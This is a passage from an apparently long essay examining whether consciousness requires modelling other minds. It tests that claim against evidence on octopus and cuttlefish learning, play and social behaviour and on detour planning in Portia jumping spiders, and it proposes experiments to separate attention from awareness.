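Many researchers now think evidence like this at least deserves to be taken seriously. *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (2024) reports "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds. It claims "at least a realistic possibility" of such experience in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including cephalopods, and calls it irresponsible to ignore that possibility. Quanta Magazine (2024) described the declaration as a new consensus, but *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* calls it a broad overstatement that could harm research.

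The two phrases mean very different things. A ten percent chance that octopuses suffer might be realistic enough to affect how people should treat them, but it would only slightly weaken the requirement claim, that nothing can be aware without a history of modelling other minds. If the probability of premise A is only 0.1, the argument from octopuses still allows the requirement claim a probability of 0.9 or higher. The declaration is good evidence that scientists take octopus awareness seriously, but judging whether awareness requires social life takes a better estimate of how probable octopus awareness is.

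### Unlimited associative learning

The neurobiologist Simona Ginsburg and the evolutionary biologist Eva Jablonka have a theory that uses learning as a marker of experience. They prefer this marker because behaviour that merely seems human can mislead researchers, and requiring a cortex would exclude most animals from the start.

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, compare the problem to the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of capacities that are together enough for it. For awareness, the proposed list has eight items. An aware animal:

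- makes information available throughout its brain;
- combines features into whole objects;
- attends selectively;
- represents the world and its own body;
- integrates information over time;
- evaluates things as good or bad;
- acts through a body;
- distinguishes itself from everything else.

The last item mainly requires an animal to tell the effects of its own movements from changes in the world, as an octopus must when it turns its eye, so it is less social than it may sound. The theory is that a living animal with all the items on the list is aware, which leaves open whether any of them is necessary.

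The marker is a kind of learning that seems to need everything on the list. Ginsburg and Jablonka call it unlimited associative learning because an animal capable of it could never exhaust the associations open to it in a lifetime. It has five features:

- **Compound stimuli:** the animal learns about a combination of features, such as a striped ball with a particular smell.
- **Novel stimuli:** the combination had no meaning for it before.
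- **Second-order conditioning:** once the ball predicts food, the animal can learn that a light predicts the ball, and so build up a chain.
- **Trace conditioning:** it can connect two events even if the first is over before the second begins.
- **Revaluation:** if the ball stops predicting food and starts predicting a shock, the animal quickly changes its behaviour.

The theory includes the conjecture that octopuses, squid and cuttlefish have all five features, along with most vertebrates and some arthropods, such as honey bees. If so, awareness probably evolved separately in these three groups. But researchers have usually studied the features one at a time. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka know of no experiment, even in rats or pigeons, that combined second-order and trace conditioning with compound stimuli.

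The evidence for cephalopods is uneven. Cuttlefish can switch to a different coloured marker when the reward moves, which is close to revaluation. They can also choose correctly hours after a crab has gone, so they can bridge long gaps in time, but this kind of memory task is not strictly trace conditioning. None of the octopus and cuttlefish experiments described so far tested second-order conditioning.

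Ginsburg and Jablonka's evidence for compound learning comes from an experiment in which octopuses received shocks for attacking a red ball. They stopped attacking it but continued to approach a white ball of the same shape. *Designing Brains for Pain* objects that a simple circuit, in which signals travel only forwards, can explain this learning, so the learning gives no reason to attribute feelings to octopuses. A model that reproduces the behaviour does not show that the octopus's brain works that way, but if such a circuit could do the task, the task does not require all eight capacities. The octopuses also may not have learned about a combination of features. They could have avoided anything as dark as the red ball, whatever its shape. To rule this out, researchers would need to test whether the octopuses still attacked dark objects of other shapes.

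Under the theory, awareness also has many uses for a solitary animal. *Consciousness*, a 2025 paper on the functions of consciousness, lists learned social signals as only one of the things this kind of learning makes possible. Others include retrieving memories of past scenes, keeping plans in mind and making educated guesses in new situations.

Using unlimited associative learning as evidence against the requirement claim would partly assume the conclusion. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka acknowledge that their list is incompatible with higher-order theories, on which a mental state becomes conscious only when the animal represents that state. They reply that higher-order theorists have no convincing evidence that this representation is needed. That may be true, but finding that octopuses learn in all five ways would not be evidence that it is unnecessary.

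Experiments on humans could give the marker more independent support. The theory predicts that if researchers prevent people from consciously seeing a stimulus, for instance by showing a second image immediately afterwards, people will still learn about it in simple ways but not in these advanced ones. The same should be true of people with blindsight. If people could still do trace conditioning with stimuli they were unaware of, that alone would cast serious doubt on the marker. Even if the marker is sound, an animal that lacks this kind of learning might still be aware.

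### Would an octopus claim to be aware?

Graziano doubts that clever behaviour of any kind will answer the question. In an extract from his book *Rethinking Consciousness* (2019), published by Literary Hub, he argues that octopuses need attention because they hunt by sight, which produces more information than any brain can fully process. He thinks they probably have a body schema, and perhaps a separate one for each arm. In that sense an octopus knows about itself as well as the things around it, but Graziano considers this only objective awareness.

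Graziano then imagines a device that plugs into an octopus's brain and puts the information there into words. It might report that there is a fish, that the octopus has many limbs, and that turning the lid will open the jar. According to attention schema theory, it would report that the octopus experiences the fish only if the octopus's brain contained an attention schema, and nobody knows whether it does. He suggests that consciousness might be irrelevant to the animal if its brain has no such schema.

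The example is useful because it specifies what to look for, but its conclusion depends on his theory. Someone who thinks that pain can exist without any model of it will not conclude that the octopus feels nothing just because the device does not report experience. A newborn baby's brain might contain no information of the form "I am having an experience", and most people would still think the baby feels pain. The device would also be harder to build than it sounds, because its designers would have to know which patterns of activity represent the octopus's attention before it could put them into words. It therefore could not discover an attention schema they had not already identified.

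Graziano also warns that people see minds everywhere, including in puppets and houseplants, and that an octopus's large eyes make the impression especially strong. He thinks the experts who study octopuses may be the least reliable judges because the animals charm them. His warning is fair for anecdotes from aquariums but applies less to Crook's place-preference test, in which software tracked where the octopuses went. Graziano says biologists understand octopus nervous systems too poorly to tell whether the animals are conscious.

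### Humphrey's denial and the evidence of play

Humphrey goes further and concludes that octopuses feel nothing. He thinks sentience probably arrived with mammals and birds about 200 million years ago. He insists that if sentience evolved by natural selection, it must affect how animals behave, so scientists should be able to detect it from outside. In his summary of his book, he gives three reasons for thinking they will not find it in octopuses: octopuses show no signs of "reveling in sensation", as chimpanzees, dogs and ravens do; they do not have a strong grasp of themselves as individuals; and they do not seem able to read minds.

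Humphrey's argument from body temperature starts with the idea that sensations depend on feedback between sensory and motor parts of the brain. He says that nerve signals travel about 5 percent faster for each degree of warming, so they would have more than doubled in speed when the ancestors of mammals and birds warmed from about 15 °C to 37 °C. A constant body temperature would also have helped keep the feedback stable from day to day.

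Humphrey's proposal is speculative even for mammals, as he admits that he has no detailed model of the nerve circuits involved. It also may not exclude every octopus. An octopus on a tropical reef at 27 °C is more than halfway from the lower of his two temperatures to the higher, and the sea's temperature changes slowly. Humphrey does not say how fast or how steady a brain must be.

Biologists can observe play. In 1999, Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported giving floating pill bottles to eight giant Pacific octopuses. Two repeatedly blew jets of water at the bottle, and the tank's current carried it back to them. In *When Do Octopuses Play?* (2006), Michael Kuba and colleagues gave Lego objects to 14 common octopuses over seven days, and nine did something that looked like play. Hunger made no significant difference. The octopuses mostly explored the objects first and began to play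 only after a few days, so the playful behaviour was probably not just a test of whether the Lego was edible.

Humphrey prefers more ordinary explanations for such behaviour. Octopuses also use jets of water to drive away things that bother them, and an animal in a bare tank may handle the same object repeatedly because it has nothing else to handle. Playing with an object is not quite the same as seeking a sensation for its own sake. A better test would give octopuses a way to produce something useless but noticeable, such as a stream of bubbles across the skin, and check whether they kept producing it once it was no longer new.

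Even if octopuses never seek out sensations for enjoyment, that would be rather weak evidence that they feel nothing. An animal that is vulnerable whenever it leaves its den may have good reasons not to amuse itself. An animal could also feel pain or hunger without enjoying sensations for their own sake.

Humphrey's remaining reasons are closer to a social theory than his emphasis on warm blood suggests. He came to his view after observing gorillas, which had plenty of food but difficult family relationships, and he still thinks that sentience is useful for understanding others. He suggests that frogs may lack sentience because they have no need for psychology. He argues that if someone engineered an octopus to have sensations like ours, its stronger sense of self would hardly help it survive, and the new genes would soon disappear. This argument depends on sensations having no important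 use in a solitary life, which is false if a nonsocial theory is correct. Nobody can therefore use it against premise A in a fair test of the social theories, although the arguments from temperature and play remain.

Humphrey also thinks that sentience may need a structure like the visual cortex, because people and monkeys with blindsight have lost their visual cortex. Octopuses have no such cortex, but birds also lack mammals' layered cortex, and Humphrey is sure that parrots are sentient. The structure must therefore be able to take different forms, and biologists do not yet know enough about octopus brains to say that octopuses lack it.

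### Whether an octopus has one mind

In *The Octopus and the Unity of Consciousness* (2017), the philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante questioned whether an octopus could be only one subject of experience, as the discussion so far has assumed. An octopus's arms can do a great deal without detailed instructions from the brain, so its experiences, if it has any, might not all belong to a single point of view, and an arm might even have experiences of its own.

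The maze experiments count against the most extreme version of this idea, because they show that the brain and arms share a lot of information. Crook's recordings show that injury signals also leave the arm. But sharing information is not enough to make a single mind, since two people on the telephone also share it. Even for humans, we don't know how closely the parts of a nervous system must be connected to form one subject.

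The possibility that an octopus contains several subjects may not matter much for the argument from solitary animals, because premise A would still be true as long as one of them was aware. An arm that felt a pinch would be a particularly good counterexample to the requirement claim, because an arm has even less reason than a whole octopus to model other minds. The possibility matters more for interpreting experiments, because if the arm feels the injury while the brain only learns to avoid the place, Crook's two kinds of evidence would be about different subjects.

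### A test that separates attention from awareness

None of these experiments compares what a cephalopod does with a stimulus it is aware of and one it merely attends to. Researchers have made this comparison in people, using dots that attract attention without anyone reporting them, and in monkeys with blindsight. The proposed experiment in which a flash draws a cuttlefish's attention before it strikes at a target could be extended to do the same, in four steps:

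1. A cuttlefish learns to approach one panel after a brief flash on either side of a screen, and a different panel when there was no flash. This is its substitute for reporting whether it saw anything.
2. Researchers show rings after the flash, as in the experiment with people, and shorten the interval until the cuttlefish usually chooses the "no flash" panel. On other trials, it has to choose which side the flash was on.
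3. On further trials, a target appears after the rings, and the speed of the strike shows whether the flash has attracted attention.
4. The flash starts to predict a target on the opposite side. Researchers compare how well the cuttlefish learns to shift its attention away from flashes it usually reports and flashes it usually does not.

A cuttlefish might choose the "no flash" panel only because it is cautious. Signal detection theory, a standard way of separating caution from sensitivity, can help to rule this out. Sensitivity is

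d′ = z(flashes reported) − z(false reports)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the cuttlefish reports 30 percent of the flashes and wrongly reports a flash on 5 percent of blank trials. Its sensitivity is −0.52 − (−1.64) = 1.12. In the simplest version of the theory, an animal with that sensitivity should choose the correct side about 79 percent of the time when it has to choose. Only a clearly better score would suggest that, like the monkeys with blindsight, it uses information it cannot report.

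The experiment could turn out in several ways:

| Result | What it would mean for attention schema theory |
|---|---|
| The cuttlefish reports every flash that attracts its attention | Inconclusive, because the method has not separated attention from awareness |
| Some flashes attract attention unreported, and it learns to shift attention away only from those it reports | Supports the theory, since a cuttlefish would resemble people in losing control of attention along with awareness |
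| It learns to shift attention away equally well from both | A problem for the theory, if the panels really measure awareness |
| It never learns to shift attention away from a flash | Its attention may be too simple for the theory to predict awareness |

The second result would be especially interesting in a solitary animal because it would suggest that a model of attention can evolve for control alone. It would also fit unlimited associative learning, which predicts that when researchers hide a stimulus in this way, animals will fail advanced learning tasks but still learn simpler things about it.

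Someone who accepts Carruthers and Picciuto's account could reply that the cuttlefish is aware of nothing, and that the flashes it does not report are weaker signals, from which any animal or machine would learn less. Researchers could partly answer this by making the unreported flashes brighter until they speed up the cuttlefish's strikes as much as the reported ones do. If it could still learn to turn its attention away only from the flashes it reports, a weaker pull on its attention would not explain the difference.

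## Field observations of how solitary cephalopods are

An octopus that feels pain refutes the requirement claim only if premise B also holds, meaning that nothing in its life or ancestry required modelling other minds. In *The Inner Lives of Cephalopods*, Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton (2023) describe cephalopods as mainly solitary and without social bonds, and they report no experimental evidence that any cephalopod can take another animal's perspective. But biologists have hardly tested for this ability, and divers have found octopuses living in crowds and hunting with fish. Premise B depends on whether these animals need to represent what others see or want, or can rely on learned or inherited rules about how others look and move.

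### Crowded octopuses in Jervis Bay

Two patches of sea floor in Jervis Bay, on the south coast of New South Wales, have unusually dense populations of the gloomy octopus, *Octopus tetricus*. One seems to have formed around a discarded human object and the other around three rocky outcrops. Hing and Godfrey-Smith, in *Did they mean to do that?*, suspect that such sites grow by positive feedback, in which octopuses bring scallops home to eat, the shells pile up, and more octopuses can then dig stable dens among them. Scheel, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *A second site occupied by Octopus tetricus at high densities*, found 10 to 15 octopuses at the rocky site on eight days.

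In 2016, David Scheel, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Matthew Lawrence published an analysis of 52 hours of video from the first site, where three to ten octopuses appeared each day. University of Sydney's *Octopuses shed their asocial reputation* (2016) reports 186 interactions. According to Scientific American's *Octopuses Are Surprisingly Social--and Confrontational*, these took up more than seven hours of the footage and included 345 colour changes and 512 physical actions. Of the physical actions, 72 percent were reaches towards another octopus, and the animals seldom touched.

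Colour helped to predict how an encounter would end. When a dark octopus approached another that also turned dark, they were more likely to fight. An octopus that turned pale was usually about to retreat. Aggressive octopuses also stood tall with their arms and web spread, sometimes on debris that rose above the sea floor.

These are real signals, but an octopus does not have to understand a rival's intentions to use them. It could simply tend to back away from dark, tall octopuses unless it is ready to fight. Much of the contact at the two sites also consists of octopuses trying to evict one another from dens, which is very different from the lasting relationships that many social theories emphasise.

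The Jervis Bay sites are unusual even for gloomy octopuses, which Hing and Godfrey-Smith note are almost always alone around Sydney. Scheel told Science Friday's *Eight arms that send a message* (2016) that the literature contains hints of social interaction in at least 12 of the roughly 300 known octopus species. Biologists have barely watched most of the others, so the true number could be much higher. Scheel thinks the Jervis Bay octopuses tolerate one another because the site offers a little shelter surrounded by plenty of food. If he is right, an ordinarily solitary octopus can adjust to neighbours when it has to, and its ancestors may have done so many times.

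### Throwing debris at neighbours

Gloomy octopuses also throw shells, silt and algae. An octopus gathers the material in its arms, brings its siphon under the web between them, and blows it out with a jet of water. Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues (2022), in *In the line of fire*, counted 102 throws in about 21 hours of video from 2015, during which roughly ten octopuses interacted 1,543 times. Two females made 66 percent of the throws. About half the throws came within two minutes of an interaction with another octopus, and many of the rest were part of cleaning a den.

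Seventeen throws hit another octopus, and the researchers think some were aimed. Octopuses usually throw from between their two front arms. Of the 14 throws made through a different gap, which changes the angle, six hit another octopus (43 percent), compared with 11 of 84 ordinary throws (13 percent). Octopuses also threw silt more often around interactions, and threw harder when their colour was dark or uniform. Den cleaning would not explain the unusual choice of arms, although an octopus might accidentally hit a neighbour it happened to be facing while it cleaned.

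The statistics are weaker than they look because one female made nine of the 17 hits in about an hour, eight of them on the same neighbour. The test comparing the two kinds of throw treats every throw as independent, so the habits of one octopus could account for much of the difference. A sequence from 2016 adds some support. A female threw material ten times, and five of the throws hit a male who had repeatedly tried to mate with her. He ducked four times, the first two after she had released the material and the last two while she was still preparing to throw.

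The male probably learned to use her preparations as a cue to predict what came next. Aiming requires knowing where a target is but not considering its point of view, and some octopuses seem to have thrown debris at a camera too. Godfrey-Smith and colleagues never saw an octopus that had been hit throw anything back or immediately start a fight. The throws may still help octopuses manage their neighbours, but nothing about them yet suggests that the thrower considers what its target perceives.

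### Shared dens and schools

The larger Pacific striped octopus comes closest to having relationships. Reports from the 1970s and 1980s describe groups of up to 40, with dens less than a metre apart and some dens that held a pair. *Behavior and Body Patterns of the Larger Pacific Striped Octopus* (Caldwell, Ross and colleagues, 2015) describes 24 captive adults, all from one place in Nicaragua. The researchers let four male-female pairs share a tank, and one pair shared a den for more than three days in a row at least four times. This pair mated daily and seemed to share prey, eating beak to beak.

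Beak-to-beak mating is unusual, since most octopuses mate at arm's length or with the male on the female's back, but it does not show a pair bond. *A behavioral and genetic study of multiple paternity* reports it in about a quarter of matings in another species, *Octopus oliveri*, whose members sometimes ate each other in a communal tank. Caldwell and colleagues did not design their observations to test for pair bonds, and they do not know whether wild striped octopuses recognise one another. Common octopuses do behave less aggressively towards individuals they have met before, but they could do this by remembering a neighbour's smell or appearance, without knowing what the neighbour is thinking.

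Squid are more gregarious than octopuses. *Signals of intent among Octopus tetricus* (Scheel, Godfrey-Smith and Lawrence, 2015) contrasts the many published studies of signalling in schooling squid and cuttlefish with the few on octopuses. But computer simulations can reproduce a school's movements with a few rules, such as keeping a set distance from neighbours and matching their direction. A squid that follows such rules has to track other squid's bodies but need not represent their minds. It may need to do more when courting a mate or confronting a rival.

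Some cuttlefish seem to be much more solitary. *Natural Habitat and Wild Behaviors of the Dwarf Cuttlefish, Ascarosepion bandense* (2025) reports no direct interactions between the wild cuttlefish observed, although some were within a metre of each other and two had scars that may have come from bites. In the laboratory, the same species uses several distinct skin patterns in courtship and fights. Brief observation in the wild can therefore make a cephalopod look more solitary than it is, and crowded tanks can make it look more social.

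### Hunting with fish

The day octopus, *Octopus cyanea*, usually lives apart from other octopuses but often hunts with fish. It reaches into crevices and spreads its web over rocks and coral, which flushes out prey that the fish cannot get at. Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues used a pair of cameras to film 13 of these groups in the Red Sea, each with one octopus and up to nine fish, and reconstructed 3.5 hours of the animals' movements in three dimensions (*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, 2024).

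To find out who led, the researchers looked for moments when one animal moved away from another. If the second animal followed, they counted a pull by the first, and if the first gave up and came back, they counted an anchor by the second. They found 516 pulls and 664 anchors. Goatfish, especially those in a blue colour phase, pulled most often. The octopus anchored most often and had the most influence in the group when pulls and anchors were combined. They conclude that goatfish explore and suggest where to go, while the octopus decides whether and when the group moves.

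It may be too much to say that the octopus "decides." The fish depend on it to flush out prey, so they have a reason to return whenever it stays put, whatever its reason for staying. A crevice full of shrimp would also keep the fish in one place.

The octopus seems to make use of what the fish do. Alone, it spread its web an average of 7.64 times in 100 seconds, for 4.61 seconds each time. With blue goatfish present, the averages were 2.36 times and 13.82 seconds. Multiplying these gives about 35 seconds of web-spreading per 100 seconds alone and 33 with goatfish, so the octopus spent a similar amount of time on far fewer places. Longer attempts probably mean more food. In an experiment on the Great Barrier Reef, researchers put pieces of plastic pipe near octopuses, some baited with prawn and some empty. Octopuses kept their webs over the baited pipes for longer. They were about equally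 likely to try baited and empty pipes, but around 95 percent of the time they chose pipes that fish had already attacked.

Octopuses sometimes punch the fish they hunt with, driving them away with a sudden thrust of one arm. In *Octopuses punch fishes during collaborative interspecific hunting events*, Sampaio, Seco and colleagues (2020) described eight punches from about a month of fieldwork in Israel and two months in Egypt. After some punches, the octopus immediately searched the place where the fish had been. When it gained nothing obvious, the researchers suggest that it may have been acting out of spite or punishing the fish to make it cooperate later. The 2024 study found that the usual targets were blacktip groupers, which wait for prey and contribute little to the search. Punching was less likely when blue goatfish were present and when the group covered more ground.

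Punishment would be impressive because the octopus would be trying to change a partner's future behaviour. To show that octopuses punish fish, researchers would have to follow individual fish and find that they contributed more after being punched, and that octopuses punched less when punching could make no difference. For now, a tendency to hit fish that sit too close to the food explains most of the pattern. Schnell and colleagues similarly point out that octopuses could learn to coordinate with fish by associating the fish's movements with food. Even so, an octopus that avoids other octopuses can interact in complicated ways with several other species at once.

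### Displays for a particular audience

A courting male mourning cuttlefish, *Sepia plangon*, sometimes swims between a female and a rival male, with male colours on the side facing the female and female colours on the side facing the rival. The rival then has less reason to interrupt. Culum Brown and colleagues published the finding in 2012, using photographs of 108 groups and 138 males from six years of fieldwork, according to Live Science's *Tricky Cuttlefish Put on Gender-Bending Disguise*. Males used the disguise 39 percent of the time when there was one female and one rival, and never in any other situation.

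National Geographic's *Cuttlefish woos female and dupes male with split personality skin* explains that a second rival might expose the deception and attack, while a second female might make it too hard to point the right pattern at everyone. Brown also thought that one rival in the photographs had seen through the trick. A cuttlefish that understood what each onlooker could see would behave this way, but so would one that followed a rule of showing the male pattern to a female on one side and the female pattern to a male on the other. That rule would not apply with two rivals or two females, so the selective use of the disguise doesn't help distinguish the two explanations.

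Other displays depend on who is watching. The mimic octopus imitates a banded sea snake only when territorial damselfish attack it. Common cuttlefish and Caribbean reef squid use patterns that make them look larger, but not against predators that hunt by smell or taste, or against very dangerous fish. Schnell and colleagues suggest that cephalopods might consider what their audience can perceive, but they stress that nobody has formally investigated the cognition involved.

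The broadclub cuttlefish, *Sepia latimanus*, directs a display at its prey. As it approaches a crab, it turns its head white, stretches six arms forward in a tight cone and spreads the other two to the sides, while dark stripes move down its head and arms until it strikes. The stripes may camouflage the cuttlefish's movement as it closes in, a possibility that *Stealth and deception* (2025) examines. *Multiple hunting displays in wild broadclub cuttlefish* (How, van den Berg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the species uses more than one.

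Such a display can exploit the way a crab sees even if the cuttlefish knows nothing about crab vision. Butterfly eyespots startle birds, but nobody thinks butterflies understand birds. The display could have evolved because cuttlefish whose stripes happened to fool crabs ate better and left more young, or a cuttlefish might learn which pattern most often ends in a meal. Flexible use makes learning more likely, but learning how crabs react is not the same as representing what they perceive.

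For each of these behaviours, one can ask what the animal would do if it tracked another's perception and did not just follow a rule:

| Behaviour | A rule that would be enough | A result that would suggest mindreading |
|---|---|---|
| Retreating from a dark octopus | Back away from dark, tall octopuses | It ignores the threat when the other octopus cannot have seen it |
| Throwing silt at a neighbour | Throw towards whatever is a nuisance | It waits until the neighbour cannot see the throw coming |
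| Searching where a fish has struck | Search where fish strike | It ignores a fish that did not see the prey escape |
| Showing a rival the female pattern | Match each side to the sex of the animal facing it | It drops the disguise when something blocks the rival's view |
| Passing stripes over the arms near a crab | Show stripes when closing in on a crab | It stops when the crab cannot see it |

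Even these results would not be conclusive, because an animal can learn rules about eyes and screens too. A cuttlefish might drop its disguise just because it can no longer see the rival's eyes. Researchers could test for this with two screens that look different from each other but equally opaque from the front. One of them would be transparent from behind. The cuttlefish would first spend time behind each screen and learn which one it could see through. Then a rival would go behind one of them while the cuttlefish courted a female. If the cuttlefish kept up the disguise only when the rival was behind the transparent screen, it would be using its own experience of seeing to work out what the rival could see. A rule about the rival's appearance could not produce this result, because both screens would hide the rival equally well.

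### Two experiments on hidden social abilities

A solitary animal might have social abilities that it rarely uses. In 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained common octopuses to attack one of two balls of different colours, and let untrained octopuses watch them from neighbouring tanks. When the observers were later alone with both balls, they mostly attacked the one they had seen attacked, whichever colour it was. They learned faster than the trained octopuses had, and still chose the same ball five days later.

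Critics soon questioned what the observing octopuses had learned. Watching another octopus pounce on a red ball could draw an observer's attention to red balls or make it associate them with food. Either way, the observer could benefit without understanding that the other octopus wanted the ball or knew anything about it. The result is still surprising in an animal that grows up without parents and rarely has another octopus to watch. Perhaps octopuses learn from any moving animal that leads them to food, as day octopuses seem to do with fish.

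Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen (2018) tested whether MDMA, a drug that makes people feel more sociable, has the same effect on California two-spot octopuses. They put each octopus in the middle of three connected chambers. One side chamber held an object and the other a male octopus, each inside a perforated container. After a bath containing MDMA, four octopuses spent more time with the male than before and touched his container more. In people, MDMA targets a protein in the brain's serotonin system, and octopuses have a similar protein. Edsinger and Dölen concluded that serotonin's role in social behaviour is very old.

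Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019), in the critical commentary *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior*, point out that every octopus met the male first without the drug and then again after taking it. An octopus might have approached more in the second trial because it had become used to him or to the tank. Comparing these octopuses with a group that had both trials without the drug would separate the effect of the drug from that of familiarity. Four animals is also a very small sample.

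If the effect is real, it would show that octopuses can become more tolerant of company, as observations at Jervis Bay already suggest, but not that their ancestors modelled minds. The wormlike common ancestor of octopuses and humans could have passed on a chemical system that influences whether animals approach or avoid each other, without representing anybody's thoughts.

### Predators and prey as other minds

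A defender of the requirement claim can accept that octopuses mostly live alone and still reject premise B, because an octopus benefits from predicting what a hungry grouper, a crab or a rival guarding a mate is attending to. Schnell and colleagues also think that cephalopods have far more to gain from understanding competitors than from understanding companions. On this view, octopuses have had plenty of practice with other minds, since they live apart only from other octopuses.

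This is a good objection to the simple argument that octopuses live alone and so never needed to model anyone. But it helps only some social theories. It does not help Bridgeman's origin claim, which is about inferring the moods and motives of an animal's own species. Frith's account depends on sharing experiences, and a grouper does not share what it sees with an octopus. In Andrews and Miller's account, early animals watched their neighbours in order to stay with them. Nor does the objection help theories on which awareness evolved to manage friendships or reputations, because an octopus cannot build either with prey it eats. Fish that hunt with a day octopus might remember how it treated them, but researchers have not shown that octopuses care about their standing with fish.

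Awareness in octopuses would be easier to reconcile with Carruthers and Picciuto's account and the 2011 version of attention schema theory, because both require machinery for perceiving minds, regardless of whose minds they are. If octopuses evolved that machinery because they needed to track predators, an aware octopus would be consistent with both.

Under such a broad definition, "social" means very little. Frogs, mantises and almost every other animal that hunts by sight, or hides from animals that do, would have a social life in the relevant sense. A theory that relied on this definition would no longer predict that baboons are more likely to be aware than octopuses because they live in groups, and comparing social with solitary species would no longer test it. It would also be hard to distinguish from theories that awareness evolved for hunting and escape.

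How much the defence helps depends on what counts as modelling a mind. If freezing when a large fish turns towards the octopus is enough, premise B is false for octopuses, but the requirement is then so weak that almost every active animal meets it. If an animal must represent what the fish sees, the requirement is substantial, and the field observations give little reason to think that octopuses meet it. Anyone who accepts that octopuses are aware and keeps this stricter version of the requirement claim has to predict that octopuses, or at least their ancestors, could represent what another animal sees. The two-screen test could check this prediction for living octopuses. A pass would rescue the requirement claim from this counterexample, but a failure would be weaker evidence, because octopuses might be bad at using screens or might have lost an ability that their ancestors had.

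## Spiders, reptiles, bears and orangutans as further cases

So far the argument has depended almost entirely on octopuses and cuttlefish. It would need evidence from other animals if these turned out to feel nothing or to have had ancestors with demanding social lives. Spiders are a natural choice because most live alone and their lineage split from those of molluscs and vertebrates more than 500 million years ago.

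The most impressive case is probably *Portia*, a genus of tropical jumping spiders that hunts other spiders, often by invading their webs. According to *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020), a jumping spider's brain would fit on a pinhead, and biologists estimate that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons. Young spiders have to hunt as adults do from the moment they leave the egg sac (Nelson, 2025, *Cognition in spiders*), so they have little chance to learn from a parent.

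### Detours out of sight of the prey

*Portia* often takes a roundabout route to its prey and loses sight of the prey on the way. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether the spider can choose such a route in advance. They placed each spider on top of a wooden cylinder 25 centimetres high. From there it could see two raised paths made of bent aluminium rod and a lure, a dead spider dangling above a dish. Only one path led to the lure. Each path began with a pole on the floor, so the spider had to climb down and walk to one. It could not see the lure again until it was well along the correct path.

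In some set-ups the spider had to walk away from the lure to reach the correct pole, and in some it had to pass the wrong pole first. The researchers tested 624 laboratory-raised spiders only once each, so none could have learned the correct route by trial and error. They also wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests to remove chemical trails.

Most of the spiders that went to a pole went to the correct one. The researchers used six layouts, each with the lure at either end, and the preference for the correct pole was statistically significant in five. In the sixth, very few spiders chose any pole when the lure was at one of the ends. Many spiders in the other layouts also chose neither pole, and most of these wandered about before walking off. The proportion that chose a pole varied considerably between set-ups, but there was no evidence that accuracy did. Tarsitano and Jackson suggest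 that Portia attempts a detour only when it can make out the correct route with enough confidence.

If the spider represented its own confidence, that would be a simple kind of awareness-like modelling. But it could show the same pattern without representing its confidence, by setting off whenever looking around has picked out one pole strongly enough and wandering otherwise.

In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) tested 15 species, including several of Portia, on a stricter version of the task. They surrounded the apparatus with water, which these spiders avoid, and removed the prey once the spider left its tower. All 15 species chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross and colleagues report 251 correct choices and 15 wrong ones, or 94 percent correct. But the species all belong to one subfamily and may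 have inherited the ability from a single ancestor, so the results are closer to one independent piece of evidence than to 15.

Portia also seems to recognise when it doesn't need a detour. Cross and Jackson (2019), in *Portia’s capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, sometimes added a causeway that led straight to the prey. The spiders usually took the causeway when there was one and the detour when there was not. When they had seen pieces of leaf instead of prey, they never took the detour.

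### Planning or a rule for looking

The spider on its tower may be picturing the journey ahead, but in 1979 David Hill gave a simpler explanation for the shorter detours of other jumping spiders. He proposed that when no straight path leads to the prey, the spider heads for some object that will bring it closer. This can't explain why Portia walks away from its prey to reach the correct pole. Tarsitano and Jackson also checked whether the spiders were more willing to try a detour if the route had certain simple features, such as running clockwise, and found no pattern. They recommended studying how the spiders look around before they set off.

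A jumping spider sees fine detail only with its two large front eyes, so it inspects a scene by pivoting on the spot and pointing them at one thing after another. Suppose that it follows a rule while doing this:

1. Start at the prey and follow whatever is connected to it.
2. If the connection breaks, go back to the prey and try another direction.
3. When the line reaches the ground, walk to that place.

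With this rule the spider would usually find the correct pole, even one on the far side of the tower. It would need to remember where the pole was but would not need a map of the whole route. The 2023 review *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* quotes a compatible description of Portia, in which the spider plans the initial stage of its detour by scanning the possible route.

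Whether this counts as planning depends partly on the definition, since the spider does settle on a route before moving. But it would be doing with its eyes much of what a person might do by imagining the journey. An experiment could distinguish scanning from imagining by showing the spider the near half of each path, covering it, and then showing the far half. A spider that had to trace the path in one continuous sweep should fail, while one that could combine remembered pieces should still find the way.

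Some evidence suggests that Portia remembers more than the position of a pole. Almost half of the spiders that chose the wrong path turned back at the top of its first pole, while spiders on the correct path were much less likely to turn back at that stage. The spiders couldn't see the lure from the top of either pole, and Tarsitano and Jackson do not know how the spiders told the difference. Perhaps the view from the wrong pole did not match what they had seen from the tower.

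Portia also remembers its prey. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers let a spider approach a lure, hid the lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds, and sometimes replaced it. The spiders attacked less often if the lure had changed species or colour, but not if it had only turned to face another way. In another experiment, the spiders were less likely to finish a detour if they had seen one prey item at the start and found two near the end, up to 21 minutes later, or the reverse. They noticed changes from one or two items to some other number, but not from three to four or six.

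The results are good evidence of representation, meaning stored information that stands in for something the animal can no longer see. Cross and Jackson call this "genuine cognition". It is also objective awareness, but not evidence that the spider feels anything.

### How little is known about experience in spiders

Researchers have studied feelings far less in spiders than in octopuses. Elwood (2023), in *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, finds behaviour consistent with pain in crustaceans and insects and, to a lesser extent, in spiders. None of the *Portia* experiments described here tests for pain or compares stimuli the spider notices with stimuli that affect it without its noticing.

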